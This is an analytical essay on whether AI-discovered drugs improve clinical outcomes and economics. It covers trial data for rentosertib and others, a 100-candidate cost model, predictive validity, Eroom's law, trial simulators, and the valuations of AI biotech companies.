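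The trial was mainly meant to test safety, but its lung capacity results attracted attention. Average lung capacity rose by 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. A rise is unusual because the disease normally reduces lung capacity.

Only 18 patients received the top dose and 17 received placebo. The trial's report in *Nature Medicine* gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the rise on the top dose. For placebo, the interval runs from a fall of 116.1 mL to a rise of 75.6 mL. The two averages differ by 118.7 mL, and a rough calculation from these intervals gives a margin of error of about 130 mL either way. The results are therefore just about compatible with no benefit, although a real benefit is more likely.

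Two other findings support a real effect. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review of the biology of lung scarring, notes that blood levels of several proteins linked to scarring fell. Patients on the top dose reported less trouble with coughing, though the wider quality-of-life results were "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC.

The drug looked better in early reports than in the final paper. When Insilico first announced the results in November 2024, it gave the placebo group's loss as 62.3 mL, about three times the published figure. GEN reported the top-dose group's gain at the time as 98.4 mL, the same as in the paper. The drug's advantage over placebo shrank by about a quarter, from 160.7 mL to 118.7 mL, entirely because the placebo figure changed.

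The reason for the change is unclear. Companies often announce first results before they have settled which patients to include and how to treat missed measurements, and these choices matter more in a small group. With 17 patients, a combined change of only 714 mL moves the average by 42 mL, and that much could come from two or three people's readings. *ERS Congress 2025*, a later summary of a lung conference, gives the gain on rentosertib as 188 mL, nearly double the published figure, and does not explain the difference.

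Safety was acceptable for a trial of this length. About 83% of patients on the two higher daily doses had at least one adverse event, against 71% on placebo. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment, and a few patients had low potassium. Nintedanib, a standard drug for the disease, can also cause both liver problems and diarrhoea, so taking the two drugs together may have made these side effects worse. People with lung fibrosis need treatment for years, and side effects they can tolerate for 12 weeks may eventually make them stop.

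Other experimental drugs for lung fibrosis that were not described as AI-discovered have had similar early results. The same conference summary reported that patients taking buloxibutid gained an average of 23 mL of lung capacity over 36 weeks, while the control group lost 114 mL. That is a bigger difference than rentosertib's, though over a longer period. Bexotegrast also slowed the loss of lung capacity in a 12-week trial, but its maker, Pliant Therapeutics, stopped a larger trial in 2025 after independent safety monitors raised concerns. Rentosertib's result is encouraging for a drug at this stage, but drugs with comparable results have failed later.

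### Drugs still in trials

Rentosertib's much larger, year-long Phase III trial should settle whether the benefit is real. If half of its 320 or so patients take the placebo and lung capacity varies as much as it did in Phase IIa, the margin of error will shrink from about 130 mL to about 43 mL. A benefit of 118.7 mL would be well above that margin. The margin will probably be wider, though, because patients' lung capacity diverges more over a year. Insilico also planned a Phase IIa trial of 60 patients in the US, which would help show whether the result holds outside China.

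A success would be the first strong evidence that AI can find a new target and design a drug for it that has a lasting benefit. A failure would be harder to interpret, for the same reasons as the earlier failures, unless the investigators also measure how thoroughly the drug blocks TNIK.

GB-0895, an AI-optimised asthma antibody from Generate Biomedicines, is a much narrower test of AI because there is little doubt about its target. It blocks TSLP, a protein that triggers inflammation in the airways, and an approved antibody, tezepelumab, already treats severe asthma by blocking the same protein. Patients need an injection of GB-0895 only every six months, compared with every four weeks for tezepelumab.

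Generate expects to finish enrolling 786 people in each of two Phase III trials by the first half of 2028. Main results are expected between late 2028 and early 2029, according to the trial registry. GB-0895 has a better chance of success than most drugs at this stage because its target is familiar. If it works, patients will have a more convenient treatment, but the result will provide little evidence about whether AI can find new ways to treat disease.

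Recursion's REC-4881 is at an earlier stage. It is for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease in which hundreds of growths called polyps form in the bowel and usually lead to cancer unless surgeons remove the bowel. Like REC-994, it is an existing compound being put to a new use. Takeda had developed it for cancer, and Recursion's software linked it to this disease by looking for compounds that reversed the effects of losing APC, the gene responsible.

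In December 2025, Recursion reported that 13 weeks of treatment had reduced the total amount of polyps in 12 patients by a median of 43%. The trial had no placebo group, but polyps in this disease rarely shrink that much on their own, so the result is a stronger early signal than any from REC-994. A controlled trial would still have to show that the effect lasts and that patients need less surgery or get fewer cancers.

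## Why faster discovery has not yet produced more medicines

Few AI-discovered drugs have become medicines, partly because most are still in trials. The other reason is that AI has helped with discovery but has so far shown no clear advantage in Phase II, where a gain would add much more to the supply of medicines than a gain in discovery does.

### What each improvement is worth

A simple model quantifies this by following 100 drug candidates through every stage, using success rates from Chancellor and costs from Sertkaya and colleagues. The model also uses a 68% chance that a candidate passes preclinical studies and enters Phase I, which is implied by the figures from Sertkaya and colleagues. The cost of finding a candidate is much less certain, so the model assumes $10 million.

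Without any improvement, 68 of the 100 candidates enter Phase I, 32 enter Phase II, nine enter Phase III, and regulators approve 4.5. The total cost is $4.16 billion in 2018 dollars, or $914 million per approved drug. Each of the other rows changes only one thing.

| Change | Drugs entering Phase II | Approvals per 100 candidates | Cost per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 4.5 | $914m |
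| Discovery three times as fast | 32 | 4.5 | $914m |
| Discovery at half the cost | 32 | 4.5 | $804m |
| A fifth fewer failures in Phase I (58% succeed) | 39 | 5.6 | $807m |
| A fifth fewer failures in Phase II (42% succeed) | 32 | 6.9 | $664m |
| A fifth fewer failures in Phase III (64% succeed) | 32 | 5.3 | $786m |
| Phase I success of 75% | 51 | 7.2 | $698m |
| Phase I success of 75%, but the extra drugs all fail in Phase II | 51 | 4.5 | $1,001m |

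Cutting discovery from 4.5 years to 1.5 brings approvals forward by about three years but doesn't change how many candidates succeed. It lowers the cost per approval by about 5% if the model also includes an 11% annual cost for funds tied up until approval, as Sertkaya and colleagues' model did.

Cheaper discovery is worth more because a company could spend the savings on additional candidates. If discovery cost half as much, the original budget would pay for 114 candidates and produce 5.2 approvals instead of 4.5. Santoro (2026), writing for the economics site ProMarket, gives Insilico's reported cost of getting from a target to a candidate as roughly $2.6 million. At that price, the cost per approval would fall by 18%.

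Santoro's claim that designing the molecule "was never the expensive part" is a little too strong. In the model, finding candidates accounts for about a quarter of the cost per approval, since a company has to pay for 22 candidates for each one approved. This share depends heavily on the assumed cost of $10 million per candidate. If a candidate cost $20 million to find, halving that would lower the cost per approval by 19% instead of 12%, though preventing a fifth of Phase II failures would still save more.

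Preventing a fifth of Phase II failures also saves more per approval than raising Phase I success to 75%, the rate Roland found for AI-enabled programmes, even though the second change prevents more than half of Phase I failures. A drug that passes Phase I still needs a $21 million Phase II trial, which most drugs fail. At a 75% success rate, 19 more drugs enter Phase II for every 100 candidates, and total spending rises by about a fifth. That money is well spent if the extra drugs are as good as the others, but if they all fail, each approval costs 10% more than without AI.

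The model also gives a rough estimate of what AI may have achieved already. If AI halves the cost of discovery, raises Phase I success to 75% and leaves Phase II success unchanged, 100 candidates would lead to 7.2 approvals at $628 million each, which would be a large improvement. The estimate is generous because familiar targets and repurposed drugs may explain part of the Phase I result. Even if it is right, the improvement would hardly show in the approval figures yet.

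In *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2021), Andreas Bender and Isidro Cortes-Ciriano modelled which improvements in time, cost or success rate would do most to bring new drugs to market. They concluded that clinical success rates mattered most, and that good decisions about which compound to take forward mattered more than speed or cost. They noted that most AI research concerned how to make a given compound, and that far less had addressed which compound to make.

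Bender returned to the subject in 2026 as lead author of the *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* perspective that called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, gives a co-author's account of it. When the team modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success across the whole process, better clinical success had the greatest effect, especially around Phase II. Yet much of the work on AI still focuses on finding molecules that bind to a target, which Shaywitz compares to looking for lost keys under a streetlight.

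Some people who sell fast drug discovery agree. Abbas Kazimi, who runs Nimbus, which discovered zasocitinib, suggests in *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026) that better decisions about which molecules to advance may matter even more than speed.

### Predictive validity

To raise Phase II success, a company has to predict what a drug will do in patients before many patients have taken it. Laboratory tests often predict this badly. For example, VRG50635 repaired the waste-disposal system in nerve cells taken from people with ALS, but produced no measurable benefit for the patients in its trial.

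*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models this problem mathematically. It defines predictive validity as the correlation, ρ, between candidates' scores on a test and their results on a later, more definitive measure, such as success in patients. A test with a ρ of 1 ranks the candidates in exactly the right order, while one with a ρ of 0 ranks them no better than chance.

A simplified version of their model fits in one line. If a team tests many candidates and picks the one with the highest score, then:

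expected quality of the pick = ρ × its test score

Test score and quality are both measured in standard deviations above the average candidate. The best of 1,000 candidates will typically score about 3.24. If the correlation between score and quality (ρ) is 0.4, that candidate's expected quality is 0.4 × 3.24 = 1.30. Testing ten times as many candidates raises the top score only to 3.85, and the expected quality to 1.54. Improving the test to ρ = 0.5, while still testing only 1,000 candidates, raises the expected quality to 1.62.

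So a modest improvement in the test helps more than ten times as much testing. Scannell and Bosley found the same in their full model across much of the range they examined, and when ρ was very low, screening more candidates barely helped. They also pointed out that most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 in the correlation small, or would have no way of measuring it, whereas everybody notices a tenfold increase in speed.

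The effect is even larger when a project relies on several tests in a row. In one example, a tenth of the candidates are truly good, and each test is set to pass only a tenth of the original set. With four tests and all the correlations at 0.9, a team has to screen 22 candidates for each good one it finds, and 9% of its final picks are duds. With the correlations at 0.3, it has to screen about 739, and 52% are duds.

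Much of AI's contribution so far has amounted to more testing. Software can assess billions of molecules or propose thousands of new ones, but it usually judges them by predicting a laboratory result, such as how tightly they bind to a protein. If that result doesn't predict much about how a drug will work in patients, even a perfect prediction of it doesn't help much. Scannell and Bosley found that adding a second test can make decisions worse when it agrees closely with the first test but poorly with the final outcome, and an AI model that scores well against laboratory data may be such a test.

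In a perspective article, Bender and colleagues distinguish between validating a model and validating the process it serves. According to Shaywitz, two models can have nearly the same overall accuracy while one is better at finding the few compounds worth pursuing and the other is better at rejecting dangerous ones. Neither model is useful unless it changes which experiments a team runs or which drugs the team drops.

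### Why biology is harder to learn than chemistry

According to Shaywitz, AI does best when it has plenty of relevant observations, a clear goal, and feedback that is quick, cheap and trustworthy. Predicting protein shapes met all of these conditions, because laboratories had spent decades measuring structures and predictions could be checked against them. Much of molecular design nearly meets them too, since chemists can make a compound and find out within weeks whether it binds.

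AI models have much less data on whether drugs help patients than on whether molecules are biologically active. Public databases list more than a million molecules with some known biological activity, but there are only a few thousand marketed drugs. A company learns whether a drug helps patients only once, after spending years and tens of millions of dollars, and when a drug fails, the cause is often unclear.

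Existing data are hard to combine. In the second part of their 2021 paper, Bender and Cortes-Ciriano described how drug discovery data differ from data in other fields where AI has succeeded. They warned against separating data from the hypothesis and method behind them. The same experiment can give different results in two laboratories because of details that seemed unimportant. Derek Lowe, a chemist and blogger quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, doubts that anyone knows how to clean cellular data for machine learning, or even whether it can be done.

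Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded the machine-learning drug company insitro, goes further and argues that nobody has yet measured most of the biology that matters. Her 2026 essay, "Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands", divides drug discovery into finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and matching the drug to the right patients. AI has progressed most in the second task. According to the summary of the essay in insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype*, the field risks making "better keys" for the "wrong locks".

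Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a companion to the essay, estimates that the gap is about a thousandfold. Humans have about 19,400 protein-coding genes and at least several hundred cell types. Switching off each gene in each cell type would take roughly ten million experiments, without counting different doses, disease stages or gene combinations. Scientists have so far tested about 10,000 such changes in fewer than 100 cellular settings, almost all of them lab-grown cell lines.

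More data does not guarantee better coverage. The AlphaFold database of protein structures takes up one or two terabytes, while existing human cell data take up 10 to 50. Researchers solved the problem of predicting protein structures with the smaller collection because proteins fold by the same physics in every species, which let them learn from bacteria, plants and animals together. They can't combine species this way to study brain diseases. The two most widely used mouse models of Alzheimer's disease reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes seen in human patients.

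Koller has a commercial interest in this argument, since insitro's business is finding mechanisms of disease. But outside evidence supports her main point. One study followed 640 drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008. Of those that failed, 57% failed because they did not work well enough and 17% because they were unsafe. Drugs are also 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetic evidence links their target to the disease. A natural mutation that protects people from a disease, for instance, is a kind of experiment in humans, so it tends to have higher predictive validity than a test in mice.

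Deep Phenotype acknowledges that some drugs that did not work had the right target. Better chemistry could prevent some of these failures, so AI's strengths and weaknesses do not divide neatly between Phase I and Phase II.

AstraZeneca's results show how much a drug company can gain from better decisions. Between 2005 and 2010, 4% of its drug candidates completed Phase III successfully, close to the 5% in the model. The company then began requiring stronger evidence about each drug's target, its exposure in the body and the choice of patients. The rate rose to 19% for 2012 to 2016. AstraZeneca's own staff reported these figures, and other changes at the company may have contributed, but an improvement of that size would be worth far more than any plausible gain in the speed of discovery.

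The industry has been moving towards targets it already knows. Consultants at L.E.K. found that a quarter of the roughly 13,600 drug-target pairings in the 2024 pipeline involved 37 targets. The number of new targets entering the pipeline each year had fallen from around 100 before the pandemic to 30. Peter Hamley, who runs the biotech Scripta Therapeutics, suggests in European Biotechnology's *Where will AI actually move the needle in drug discovery?* that cheaper chemistry could lead even more companies to pursue the same targets. If every company can quickly design a molecule for a popular target, patients may get yet another similar drug before the first one for a neglected disease.

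### Earlier technologies and Eroom's law

People had high hopes for computers in drug discovery long before machine learning became popular. Fortune magazine put computer-designed drugs on its cover in 1981. Over the following decades, several technologies improved by factors that would be extraordinary in most industries. Scannell and Bosley list some of them:

| Technology | Improvement |
|---|---|
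| Combinatorial chemistry | About 800 times as many drug-like molecules per chemist per year, over the 1980s and 1990s |
| DNA sequencing | More than a billion times faster since the 1970s |
| Working out protein structures by X-ray | At least 1,000 times fewer hours of work than 50 years earlier |
| High-throughput screening, in which robots test large libraries of compounds | A tenfold fall in the cost of testing since the mid-1990s |

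Over the same period, new drugs became more expensive to develop. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Scannell and colleagues called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes computer chips doubling in power every couple of years. At that rate, research spending per new drug rose about 100-fold over the 60 years.

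Scannell and Bosley suggest that companies have used up the laboratory models that best predict results in humans. A good model leads to good drugs, the disease becomes treatable, and companies have less reason to keep working on it. Researchers are left with the diseases for which they have no good model. In the calculation above, even a small fall in average predictive validity could cancel out a tenfold gain in speed. Their hypothesis is hard to test because few companies measure how well their models predict. Another explanation is that companies made the easiest discoveries first, but Scannell and Bosley find this too vague, because people who offer it rarely say which discoveries they mean and tend to underestimate how hard the early ones were.

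An episode from the 1990s resembles AI's record so far. In 1991, about 40% of drug failures happened because the body did not absorb or process the drug well. Companies introduced quick laboratory tests for these properties, and by 2000 the share had fallen to about 10%, according to Deep Phenotype. The tests improved the molecules, but failures for lack of benefit did not become rarer over the same period, and the cost of a new drug kept rising.

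This history is a reason for caution about AI, but it doesn't show that the earlier technologies were useless. Regulators came to demand more evidence, and each new drug had to compete with better existing ones, so costs might have risen even more without faster screening and sequencing.

The decline may also have ended. In 2020, Scannell and researchers at Boston Consulting Group reported that the number of new drugs per dollar had been rising modestly since about 2010. AI cannot have caused that improvement, because AI-native biotechs had hardly any drugs in trials before 2015. But the improvement makes AI's effect harder to measure, since a rise in approvals over the next decade could just be the continuation of a trend that began without AI. Hamley, however, wrote in 2026 that new medicines still appear to be taking longer and costing more.

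### Young drugs and newer models

Defenders of AI reply that it is too early to expect results. This is a good answer to critics who point to the lack of approvals, since even a doubled success rate would have produced few or none by now. Brendan Frey, co-founder of the AI biotech Deep Genomics, thinks the number of AI drugs in trials is the wrong measure too, and writes in the subtitle of *Why AI for drug discovery will far exceed current expectations* (2025) that it "misses the point".

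The time drugs take to reach approval explains the unremarkable Phase II results less well, because those results arrive years before approvals do. The samples are small, but they are the first direct evidence on the most important question, which is whether drugs discovered with AI are more likely to work in patients.

Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) cites experts who attribute the sector's difficulty in raising money more to the economy and regulation than to failures of the technology. A lack of funding can stop a good drug from being developed, but it doesn't explain why VRG50635 reached its target without helping patients.

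The stronger reply is that the drugs now finishing trials were discovered with older AI. A drug takes an average of 75 months to go from the start of preclinical studies to the end of Phase II, so one that finishes Phase II in December 2026 typically became a candidate around September 2020. That was before DeepMind released AlphaFold's database of structures and two years before ChatGPT. Today's models are far more capable, and their effect on trials is unknown.

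Nimbus uses such models throughout its work. Kazimi describes a team that spent nine days building a custom model of its molecules' acidity in order to remove a risk to the heart. In another project, AI coding agents took about a week to rewrite and extend a large program that compares the shapes of molecules, a job that might once have taken months. Nimbus is also developing agents that assess targets, which is closer to the decision that determines Phase II success.

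Biological data are also growing quickly. In 2022, the largest experiment of its kind switched off genes in 2.5 million cells from two cell lines. By 2026, the company Xaira had measured 25.6 million cells in sixteen settings, including stem cells, and used its data to train a model, X-Cell. Xaira reports that X-Cell can predict responses in a kind of human immune cell it was not trained on. If models can generalise like this, researchers may not need to run all ten million experiments.

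AI does not have to understand a disease completely to predict which drugs will work. Shaywitz notes that a genetic link, a reliable blood marker or a pattern that AI finds in patient records could be enough, even if nobody can explain it. Koller also thinks that AI will eventually transform health, and that models of particular diseases would be useful long before anyone has a complete model of human biology.

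These are good reasons to expect future drugs to do better than past ones, but they are not yet evidence that the drugs will. At the average pace, a candidate chosen today would finish Phase II in early 2033. Even if it entered Phase I 12 months after being chosen, as rentosertib did, it would not finish Phase II until mid-2031.

### Shorter trials and simulated ones

That wait could itself become shorter. Deep Phenotype estimates how much time AI could save between the choice of a candidate and the launch of a drug, which it puts at 108 months:

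| Part of the process | Months | Share AI could remove | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating and following patients | 54 | None | 0 |
| Setting up and running trials | 26 | 40–60% | 10.4–15.6 |
| Regulatory review | 16 | None | 0 |
| Preclinical work | 12 | 10–25% | 1.2–3.0 |
| Total | 108 | 11–17% | 11.6–18.6 |

Half of the time is spent waiting to see what happens to patients. Companies that sell trial software often promise to cut timelines by 30–50%. Deep Phenotype accepts savings of about that size, but only for setting up and running trials. Even that may be optimistic. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski that AI would probably help with statistics and paperwork, but not with negotiating with hundreds of hospitals or enrolling their patients.

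The estimate assumes no change in regulatory review times, which governments could shorten. Around the start of October 2026, US health regulators announced initiatives to speed up drug trials, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters story. A federal health official said the programme could help create a path for predictive AI in clinical development. If regulators also halved the time they take to review a drug, the total saving would rise to between 18% and 25%. A marker that showed earlier whether a drug was working could save more, because it would shorten follow-up. But researchers would first have to prove that the marker predicts the real outcome, which also takes years of trials.

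Some companies want to predict the result of a trial before it starts. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, simulates patients who match a trial's entry criteria and models how they would respond to the drug. In July 2026, it gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials whose results were not yet known. By October, six of the forecasts could be checked, and five were right. One of the five was that del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, would fail. Novartis's chief executive had expected the drug to earn $5 billion a year at its peak.

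Forecasts given to a journalist in advance are much better evidence than explanations given afterwards. Still, somebody flipping a coin would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time, and a well-informed analyst would do better than a coin by looking at earlier trials of the same drugs. A few dozen more forecasts, with probabilities, would show whether the simulation improves on that.

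The model of 100 candidates shows how accurate such a simulator would have to be. Suppose it catches 80% of the drugs that would fail Phase II but also rejects 20% of those that would pass. A company that used it just before Phase II would save money on trials, but approvals would fall from 4.5 to 3.6. The cost of each approval would rise from $914 million to $980 million, because the company would already have paid to discover and test the good drugs it rejected. If the simulator were 95% accurate for both groups, the cost per approval would fall, but only by 8%.

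The same simulator would be far more valuable at the beginning. If it could predict approval with 80% accuracy as soon as a company had chosen a candidate, the cost per approval would fall by 40%, to $547 million. But the simulator would have the least data at that point, because nobody has yet given the drug to a person. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* argues that AI can't simulate the course of a disease that nobody has fully recorded in a living body. A simulator would therefore probably work first for diseases that doctors have already studied closely and treated with similar drugs.

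## Predictions about costs and company value

Forecasts about money are harder to check than forecasts about approvals. Measuring a saving requires knowing what the same project would have cost without AI, and companies don't run the same project both with and without it. Share prices are public, but they are forecasts too, because the value of a company with no drug to sell depends on what investors expect it to earn later.

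### Savings before human trials

The best-documented estimate is in the 2023 report that Wellcome paid Boston Consulting Group to write. It suggested that AI could save at least 25–50% of the time and money that companies spend before human trials. The range comes from a model of three kinds of project:

| Project | Years to a candidate, without AI | With AI | Cost without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
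| New molecule for a difficult target | 8–11 | 5–7 | $35–55m | $25–40m |
| Molecule from a known family for a familiar target | 5–8 | 3–4 | $25–40m | $15–20m |
| New use for an existing molecule | 3–5 | 2–3 | $15–30m | $10–15m |

The consultants estimated these savings rather than measuring them. They adjusted published costs for each step, then applied percentage savings based on interviews, publications and early results. The report also presents five showcase projects, but gives no monetary cost for any of them. It lists the cost of four as "not publicly available". For the fifth, zasocitinib, it gives the number of molecules chemists made, which was 300 to 500 instead of the usual 5,000 to 10,000. However, the report did not cover large language models, so it may underestimate what current AI can save.

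Even if the estimate is right, the saving per approved drug is proportionally smaller, because trials cost as much as before. Suppose each candidate in the 100-candidate model costs $45 million to find, the middle of Wellcome's range for a difficult target, and AI cuts this to $32.5 million. The cost per approved drug then falls by about a sixth, from about $1.7 billion to $1.4 billion.

Most other evidence on costs comes from companies that sell AI-led discovery. Citi, for example, repeated Exscientia's claim that AI can cut preclinical costs by about 70%. Insilico's figure of $2.6 million per candidate also comes from the company itself. Company accounts are more reliable but less informative. Recursion lost $464 million in 2024 on revenue of just under $59 million, according to Fortune, but the loss includes spending on trials, robots and a supercomputer, so it doesn't show how much it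 costs to find one candidate.

Morgan Stanley's *Why Artificial Intelligence Could Speed Drug Discovery* (2022) estimated that cutting preclinical costs by 20–40% at some US biotech companies would free enough money to successfully develop four to eight new molecules. It also estimated that modest improvements in early success rates could lead to 50 additional therapies over ten years, an opportunity worth more than $50 billion.

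The timing makes this unlikely. The analysts published their full research in June 2022, so the decade ends in mid-2032. At the average pace, a drug that entered preclinical studies in June 2022 would be approved in March 2032, which leaves about three months for the new savings to produce any approvals. Drugs already in trials could be approved sooner, but the 75 that AI-native biotechs had put into trials by January 2024 should lead to only five to ten approvals at the usual success rates.

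The forecast will also be hard to score. "Additional" means compared with a world without AI. Five extra approvals a year would be easy to miss, since the FDA's yearly total often changes by more than that.

The bank's later estimate is more ambitious. In *Can AI Reduce the Costs of Healthcare and Aging?*, Zezas and Alsford (2026) give potential savings of 25–60% in early research costs. They quote a colleague who thinks AI could raise drug approvals by 10–40%, or five to 20 more a year from a base of about 50, if it improves both timelines and the chance of success. They give no date for this increase. Raising the Phase II success rate from 28% to 39% across the industry would be enough for a 40% increase in approvals, but Zezas and Alsford acknowledge that AI is still unproven in Phase II.

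### Cheaper medicines

In January 2024, Chris Gibson, then Recursion's chief executive, told BioPharma Dive and other publications that AI would "dramatically reduce the price of medicines" within 10 to 15 years.

Gibson argued that drug companies defend high prices by pointing to their failures, since about 90% of drugs fail in trials and 90% of projects fail before that. AI would let scientists try many more ideas and discard the bad ones within hours or weeks, instead of six years later in Phase II or III. If development took three years and half of all drugs succeeded, a drug for a disease with only 500 patients might be worth the investment. More companies would then compete, and prices would fall.

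The deadline is between 2034 and 2039, but Gibson did not define "dramatically" or specify which medicines. The conditions are also demanding. For half the drugs entering trials to win approval, they would have to pass each of the four stages about 84% of the time, and only 28% now pass Phase II. A three-year timeline is even less realistic, because treating and following patients takes about four and a half years on average. Gibson offered these numbers as a "what if" and did not expect simulations to replace trials for 20 years.

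If half of all drugs succeeded, the cost per approval in the model of 100 candidates would fall from $914 million to about $243 million. Patients might still see little of the saving, because a company with a patented drug charges what health systems will pay, whatever it spent on research. Nimbus designed zasocitinib with far fewer molecules than usual, but Takeda still paid $4 billion for it because a buyer pays for expected sales. Prices would fall only if competition forced them down. Gibson expected that to happen, but rival patented drugs do not always compete on price.

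### Money invested in the field

Estimates of total investment vary with the definition of an AI company. Boston Consulting Group counted more than $18 billion invested in about 200 AI-native biotechs by June 2023, while the market research firm Citeline counted $30.6 billion in AI-driven life sciences from 2020 to early 2025, Fortune reported. Primack and Rychlewski cite a PitchBook figure of more than $40 billion in venture capital for AI biopharma this decade.

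According to PitchBook data in a second Fortune article, investment in AI drug companies peaked at about $1.8 billion in 2021. Seven years at that level would total less than $13 billion, so PitchBook's two figures must cover different groups of companies.

If the 75 drugs in trials lead to five to ten approvals, the $18 billion works out at $1.8–3.6 billion per approved drug, excluding the cost of finishing the trials. That is no lower than most estimates for the industry as a whole. But the comparison is harsh, because the money also paid for laboratories, software and later candidates.

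### Three companies after their peaks

BenevolentAI's value was unstable well before its main drug failed. In 2018, investors put in £80 million at a valuation of £1.4 billion (about $2 billion) before the new money, according to Covington (2018), a law firm that advised the company. The valuation had reportedly halved by the following year, when the Singaporean investor Temasek bought a stake, according to Endpoints News' *BenevolentAI draws $90M from Temasek amid reports of halved valuation*. This may have been partly because an existing backer, the fund manager Neil Woodford, had frozen a fund and needed to raise cash.

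BenevolentAI then went public by merging with Odyssey, a listed shell company. The deal valued it at up to €1.5 billion, according to Tech.eu's *London’s BenevolentAI lists on Euronext Amsterdam to boost drug discovery in Europe* (2022). When its eczema ointment failed in a trial in 2023, the shares fell by more than 80%. By early 2025 the company was worth about $13 million, according to Fortune. An 80% fall from $2 billion would have left $400 million, so the failed trial explains only part of the collapse.

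BenevolentAI left the Amsterdam exchange in March 2025, so its shares no longer have a public price. The company said the benefits of a listing no longer justified the cost (BenevolentAI, 2025). It merged with Osaka Holdings, an empty Luxembourg company that took over its business, shareholders and name, so the merger was not a sale to another business.

Exscientia was once worth $3 billion. It merged with Recursion in 2024 in a deal worth $688 million, according to Dubach's *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds*. Exscientia had held $508.6 million in October 2023, so much of the price probably reflected its remaining cash, which suggests the market put a low value on its drugs and software.

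Recursion's value fell from $7 billion in 2021 to $2.1 billion in early 2025. On 16 November 2026 it was $1.80 billion, at $2.90 a share, according to Wilder (2026), in *Recursion Pharmaceuticals (NASDAQ:RXRX) Given New $7.00 Price Target at JPMorgan Chase*. Recursion paid for Exscientia with new shares, so its early shareholders have lost more than the fall in total value suggests. JPMorgan cut its price target that day from $10 to $7, still more than twice the share price, and the average analyst target was $7.58. Price targets usually cover about a year, so these can be checked in late 2027.

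### How much was the wider market?

Biotech shares in general fell steeply after 2021, and in 2025 the analyst Scott Schoenhaus told Fortune that high interest rates were a major reason why AI drug companies were short of funding. The XBI, a fund that tracks an index of US biotech shares, cost $168 in early 2021 and $64 about three years ago, but had recovered to almost $170 by August 2026 (Bell, 2026, *This week in charts*). Wu (2026), in *This week in charts*, credits the recovery partly to more dealmaking and clearer regulation. By October the price had fallen to $147.86, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *State Street SPDR S&P Biotech ETF (XBI) Stock Price, News & Analysis*.

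The last column below estimates what each company would have been worth if its value had moved with the fund from early 2021. For BenevolentAI and Exscientia, the estimate uses the fund's low of $64, which attributes as much of their fall in value as possible to the market.

| Company | Peak value | Later value | Value if it had followed the XBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenevolentAI | $2bn | $13m (early 2025) | At least $760m |
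| Exscientia | $3bn | $688m (2024 merger) | At least $1.1bn |
| Recursion | $7bn | $1.8bn (November 2026) | $6.2bn |

The market could therefore explain a large part of Exscientia's decline but very little of BenevolentAI's. Recursion is the clearest example of a decline that the market doesn't fully explain, because the fund has regained most of its losses and Recursion has not. The fund nearly doubled in the year to August 2026, while Recursion's shares were close to a 12-month low in November. Interest rates may have hurt all three companies, but they cannot explain why Recursion did not recover with the fund.

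The XBI is a hard benchmark to beat because it includes companies with approved drugs and others that larger firms bought at a premium. Investors have also continued to fund AI drug companies. Xaira started in 2024 with $1 billion, and Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet spun off from Google DeepMind, raised $600 million in 2025.

### Upfront and milestone payments

AI companies often announce partnerships "worth" billions of dollars with large drug companies. Most of that sum is milestone payments, which the drug company owes only if a project reaches agreed points, such as the start of a trial, an approval or a sales target. The announced figure is the most the drug company could pay in upfront and milestone payments, and it would pay that much only if nearly everything succeeded.

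Isomorphic's first two deals are typical. Dubach reports that Eli Lilly paid $45 million upfront and promised up to $1.7 billion in milestone payments, while Novartis paid $37.5 million upfront and promised up to $1.2 billion. The upfront payments total $82.5 million, less than 3% of the combined $2.98 billion. Dubach puts the ratio of promised to upfront money at 50 to 1, apparently by comparing the $82.5 million with a total of over $4 billion that includes a third deal, with Johnson & Johnson. For Lilly and Novartis alone, the ratio is about 35 to 1.

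In the model of 100 candidates, 4.5% win approval. If all the milestones depended on approval, Isomorphic could expect roughly 4.5% of $2.9 billion, or about $130 million. Milestones due before approval are more likely to be met, and sales targets are less likely. Still, a sensible forecast is closer to $200 million than to $3 billion, unless Isomorphic's drugs do far better than average. Novartis may expect them to, since it doubled the number of projects to six in 2025.

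Buyers pay a larger share of a drug's price upfront as evidence for the drug accumulates. Takeda paid $4 billion upfront for zasocitinib, and sales milestones could bring the total to about $6 billion. Wellcome gives the first figure as the price in one place and the second in another. Takeda was willing to commit two-thirds of the total upfront because the drug had already worked in Phase II.

### How many drugs a $3 billion value implies

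A simple valuation shows how much success investors were expecting when they valued Exscientia at $3 billion. It makes five assumptions:

- Each approved drug is worth $1 billion to the company on the day of approval, which is roughly Morgan Stanley's $50 billion divided by its 50 therapies.
- All the approvals come in ten years.
- Investors want a return of 11% a year, the rate used in the cost estimates for the industry.
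- The company has no cash, partnership income or other business.
- Somebody else pays for developing the drugs.

To earn 11% a year, investors who pay $3 billion for the company today need it to be worth $3 billion × 1.11¹⁰ = $8.5 billion in ten years. If each approved drug is worth $1 billion, that takes 8.5 approvals, about as many as normal success rates would yield from all 75 drugs developed by the world's AI-native biotechs.

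The answer depends heavily on how valuable each drug is:

| Value of each approved drug | Approvals needed | Drugs entering Phase I, if 6.7% succeed | If 14% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 8.5 | 127 | 61 |
| $2bn | 4.3 | 64 | 30 |
| $4bn | 2.1 | 32 | 15 |

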